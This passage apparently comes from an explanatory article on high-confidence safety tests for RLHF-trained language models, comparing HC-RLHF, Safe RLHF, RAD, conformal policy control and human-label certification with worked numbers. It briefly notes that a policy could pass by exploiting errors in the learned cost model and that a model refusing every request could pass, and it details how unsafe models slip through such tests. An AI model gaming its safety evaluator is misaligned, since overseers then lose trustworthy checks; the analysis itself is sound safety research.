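Suppose the limit is zero and ten held-out answers have costs of −2.1, −1.4, −0.3, −1.8, 0.9, −1.2, −2.5, −0.6, 0.4 and −1.4. The average is −1.0. The squared distances from the average add up to 10.68, and dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.09. For δ = 0.1 and ten answers, t is 1.383, so

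U = −1.0 + 1.383 × 1.09 / √10 = −0.52

and the model passes. It would also pass at δ = 0.01, where U is −0.03, but not at δ = 0.005, where U is +0.12. Two of the ten answers have positive costs, which the cost model counts as harmful, but the test looks only at the average.

### Why the test works

The algorithm fails only if it returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. It returns a model only if the upper bound U on that model's average cost is at or below the limit, so a failure requires the true average to be higher than U. Because U is a valid 1−δ confidence bound, this happens with probability at most δ.

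The bound is valid because the candidate is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out prompts. Their costs are then independent measurements of the same average, which was not true of the costs during training. (The printed algorithm compares the bound on cost with zero instead of τ. Subtracting τ from each cost corrects this, and makes no difference when τ is zero.)

The proof does not depend on the training method, so a developer who ran the same test on a Safe RLHF model, and released the model only if it passed, would have the same guarantee. The stricter training constraint only makes "no solution found" less likely.

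The guarantee bounds how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, which is different from the share of returned models that are unsafe. If a training method always produces candidates slightly above the safety limit, then at δ = 0.1 up to 10% of them can pass the test, and all of those are unsafe.

Trying again after a failed test also weakens the guarantee. With ten attempts at δ = 0.1, each using new test prompts, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe model can reach 65%. Dividing δ by the planned number of attempts keeps that chance at or below 10%. Reusing the same test prompts after adjusting the model is worse, because the prompts have then influenced the training.

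### Results for HC-RLHF

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times, each time on 1,000 resampled prompts, with the cost limit τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They then measured each model's average cost on a large separate dataset, and none of the 30 exceeded the limit.

If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would have a 4% chance of producing no failures. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%, just below the 10% the guarantee allows. However, all 30 candidates passed the safety test. The experiment is evidence that the training is cautious enough in this setting, but a stronger check of the test would use candidates with true costs just above the limit.

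A second experiment compared the two methods at stricter limits. It used a 3-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts.

| Limit on average cost, τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF met the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each result comes from one training run, so the table cannot establish a failure rate for either method. It does show that a Safe RLHF model can miss a limit it was trained to meet.

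Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4, to compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

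The evidence is stronger for helpfulness, where differences this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good. For harmlessness, they would occur about 6% of the time for LLaMA and 10% for Qwen. There is no obvious reason why a stricter safety constraint would make a model more helpful, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gain.

The guarantee does not cover helpfulness, so a model that refuses every request could pass the test. The Seldonian framework allows several constraints, each with its own δ, so a developer could also require the new model to be at least as helpful as the old one. Adding that constraint would still not limit policy loss.

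### When the confidence level is wrong

The t-test assumes that the average of the held-out costs is roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable for a large sample, but rare and severe harms can make it false for a small one. Suppose one in 200 of a model's responses has a cost of 30 and the rest have a cost of −0.1. The true average is +0.05, so the model is unsafe. A test on 100 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no severe response. In that case, all the costs are identical, U is −0.1, and the model passes. With 4,000 prompts, it would pass only about 0.5% of the time.

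Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but requires a known range for the costs. If the costs must lie between −3 and 3, the earlier test on ten answers gives an upper bound of +1.04 instead of −0.52. The same average would need at least 42 answers to pass.

The test also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. Suppose the average cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and 20 on adversarial ones. If 1% of the test prompts are adversarial, the overall average is −0.79. If 5% of real users' prompts are adversarial, the average rises to +0.05 and the model exceeds the limit. Adding more test prompts in the original proportions would not reveal this.

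### What an average cost of zero means

The most serious limitation is that the test bounds a learned cost, and nothing in the training data makes a cost of zero the border between harmless and harmful. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. As with rewards, the costs of all responses to a prompt can shift by a constant without changing any comparison.

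A limit of zero on average cost would be lenient even if zero correctly separated safe responses from harmful ones. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that a model without any safety training had an average cost of about zero, although their cost model rated only 55% of its responses as safe. A model could therefore satisfy a limit of τ = 0 while almost half its responses were harmful. About 97% to 99% of responses from HC-RLHF's trained models were rated safe, but the guarantee does not require such a high rate.

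HC-RLHF constrains expected cost. Its probabilistic guarantee is that the returned model meets this constraint, not that a particular response is safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) incorrectly describes HC-RLHF as replacing the constraint on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee.

RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), the 2026 follow-up to HC-RLHF, compares the new model's costs with a reference model's at each quantile. Training must make the total reduction in cost at least κ, and the user can give more weight to the worst responses. A version that weighted only the worst responses reduced their cost compared with Safe RLHF, but had a higher average cost. The cost model rated 97% of its responses safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. In GPT-4o mini's comparisons of responses to harmful prompts from a separate benchmark, the RAD model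 won 29%, Safe RLHF won 25%, and the rest were ties.

RAD's constraint counts reductions in cost without subtracting increases. If a model reduced the cost of its best 90% of responses by 20 and increased the cost of its worst 10% by 50, the unweighted total would be 18, which is above the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst responses would be more harmful. The researchers' theorem rules this out only when no quantile gets worse, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training.

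RAD has no held-out test, but a simple one is available for rare severe costs. With 95% confidence, the highest of 299 independent costs is at or above the 99th percentile, so at most 1% of responses have a higher cost. The developer can then check whether that highest cost is acceptable. This test doesn't assume that costs are normally distributed.

All of these methods still depend on the learned cost model. Testing on held-out prompts can show that a policy has overfitted the training prompts, but it can't show that the policy has learned to exploit errors in the cost model, because the same model scores the policy's outputs in the test.

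### Labels from people

People could judge the held-out responses directly. In that case, g is the share they consider harmful minus the share the developer will tolerate, and an exact binomial calculation replaces the t-test. If people label 299 responses and find none harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the harmful share is at most 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 labels with no harmful responses. Five harmful responses in 1,000 give an upper limit of about 1.05%.

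These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of comparisons that RLHF developers collect for training. The result has a clear meaning, and the policy can't pass by exploiting a cost model. But the result still depends on the labelers, who may miss harms that take expertise to recognize or disagree about what is harmful. In Dai and colleagues' project, crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 67% of the time.

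The cost model is a poor substitute when harm is rare. The version that Dai and colleagues used to compare all their models correctly classified 86% of responses as safe or unsafe. If that accuracy applies equally to both kinds, and 2.45% of a model's responses are harmful, as for their final model, the cost model would flag about 16% of responses. Nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

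Rodrigues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, uses a small set of human labels to correct for such errors. The labels provide estimates of how often an automated judge flags harmful responses (the true positive rate) and harmless ones (the false positive rate). The underlying calculation is

harmful share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Rodrigues's test adds a margin for uncertainty in both estimated rates, and keeps the probability of certifying an unsafe model below a chosen level.

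With a weak judge, that margin can be large. In the example above, the judge's true positive rate is 86% and its false positive rate is 14%, and the formula returns 2.45%. If the developer estimates the false positive rate as 13% instead, the result rises to 3.8%. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 4,600 human labels on harmless responses, more than testing the policy directly would take. The correction is more useful when the judge makes few errors.

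*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also uses human labels to bound a judge's errors, but lets the judge decline difficult cases. With confidence 1−δ, the error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a chosen level. A developer who wanted to bound a policy's total harm would still need people to check the cases the judge declined, because those may contain the most harm.

Collecting safety labels could also improve the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a model trained on comparisons must give one of two responses a higher cost even when both are harmless. It proposes a classifier trained directly on labels instead. Dai and colleagues had found, however, that training a policy against a pure safety classifier reduced harm much less than training against their combined cost model. Developers can use comparisons to guide training and still use labels to test the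 trained policy.

### Controlling risk on average

HC-RLHF either accepts a candidate or rejects it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead adjust how far a new policy may depart from one that is known to be safe. Given a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π, they use the policy

π_β(response) ∝ min( π(response), β × π₀(response) )

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A small β gives the safe policy and a large one the optimised policy.

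Suppose the safe policy is the earlier language model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, and the optimised policy is the version that gives it 96% of the time.

| Limit β | Share of harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 20% |
| None | 96% |

If the user tolerates 5%, β can be slightly above 2. The user does not know these shares, but can estimate them without collecting responses from the untested policy, by taking the safe policy's past responses and giving more weight to those that π_β would produce more often than the safe policy does. At β = 2, each harmful response gets a weight of about 48 and each harmless one about 0.95.

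The method starts at a small β and increases it until the estimated risk is too high. Each estimate includes one imaginary response with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome. With 1,000 past responses, one of them harmful, this raises the estimate at β = 2 from 4.8% to 9.1%, so β would have to be smaller. About 19,000 past responses would be enough for β = 2 if harmful ones appeared at their expected rate.

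Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected risk is at most α, the user's tolerance, plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β changes when one data point changes. The expectation averages over possible datasets as well as over prompts. A 10% limit on expected risk therefore allows a method to choose a policy with 5% risk for nine datasets out of ten and one with 55% risk for the tenth. Even if we ignore the extra term, an expected risk of 1% implies only that the risk is below 20% with 95% confidence. The high-probability guarantee has a different weakness, since it doesn't limit how bad the model is in the fraction δ of cases where the test fails.

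The theorem requires exact weights, but these take too long to compute with several rounds of training, so the experiments used approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem modelled on biological design. Without policy control, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the problem's rules. Policy control kept this rate near the user's limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the best result because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on a language model trained by RLHF.

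### Convergence during training

Liu, Kline and Wei proved a different kind of result in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Their algorithm uses no reward or cost model. At every update, people compare new trajectories for helpfulness and harmlessness and judge whether individual trajectories are harmless. The algorithm estimates gaps in reward and safety from the shares of their answers, then adjusts a multiplier much as Safe RLHF does.

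For their faster algorithm, the average shortfall in reward and the violation of the safety constraint are both at most of order

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1−γ)

after T updates, with M people answering each question and trajectories of H steps. L measures how sensitive the estimated gaps are to errors in the shares of answers, and γ is the discount factor. The first term reflects limited training, the second limited human feedback, and the third the cutting off of long trajectories.

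This convergence rate describes how the error shrinks, but its constant is unspecified, so a user cannot calculate a limit on the error. Like a regret bound, it averages over all the policies produced during training, so it does not limit the harm done by the final one.

The method requires a lot of feedback. In a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, asking 64 people each question takes at least 5,184 answers per update. According to the theory, halving the error takes four times as many updates and more than four times as many people, so more than 16 times as many answers in total. A second algorithm asks fewer questions per update but converges more slowly. Both experiments used simulated answers. A developer would still need a held-out test to find out whether the final policy met the safety limit.
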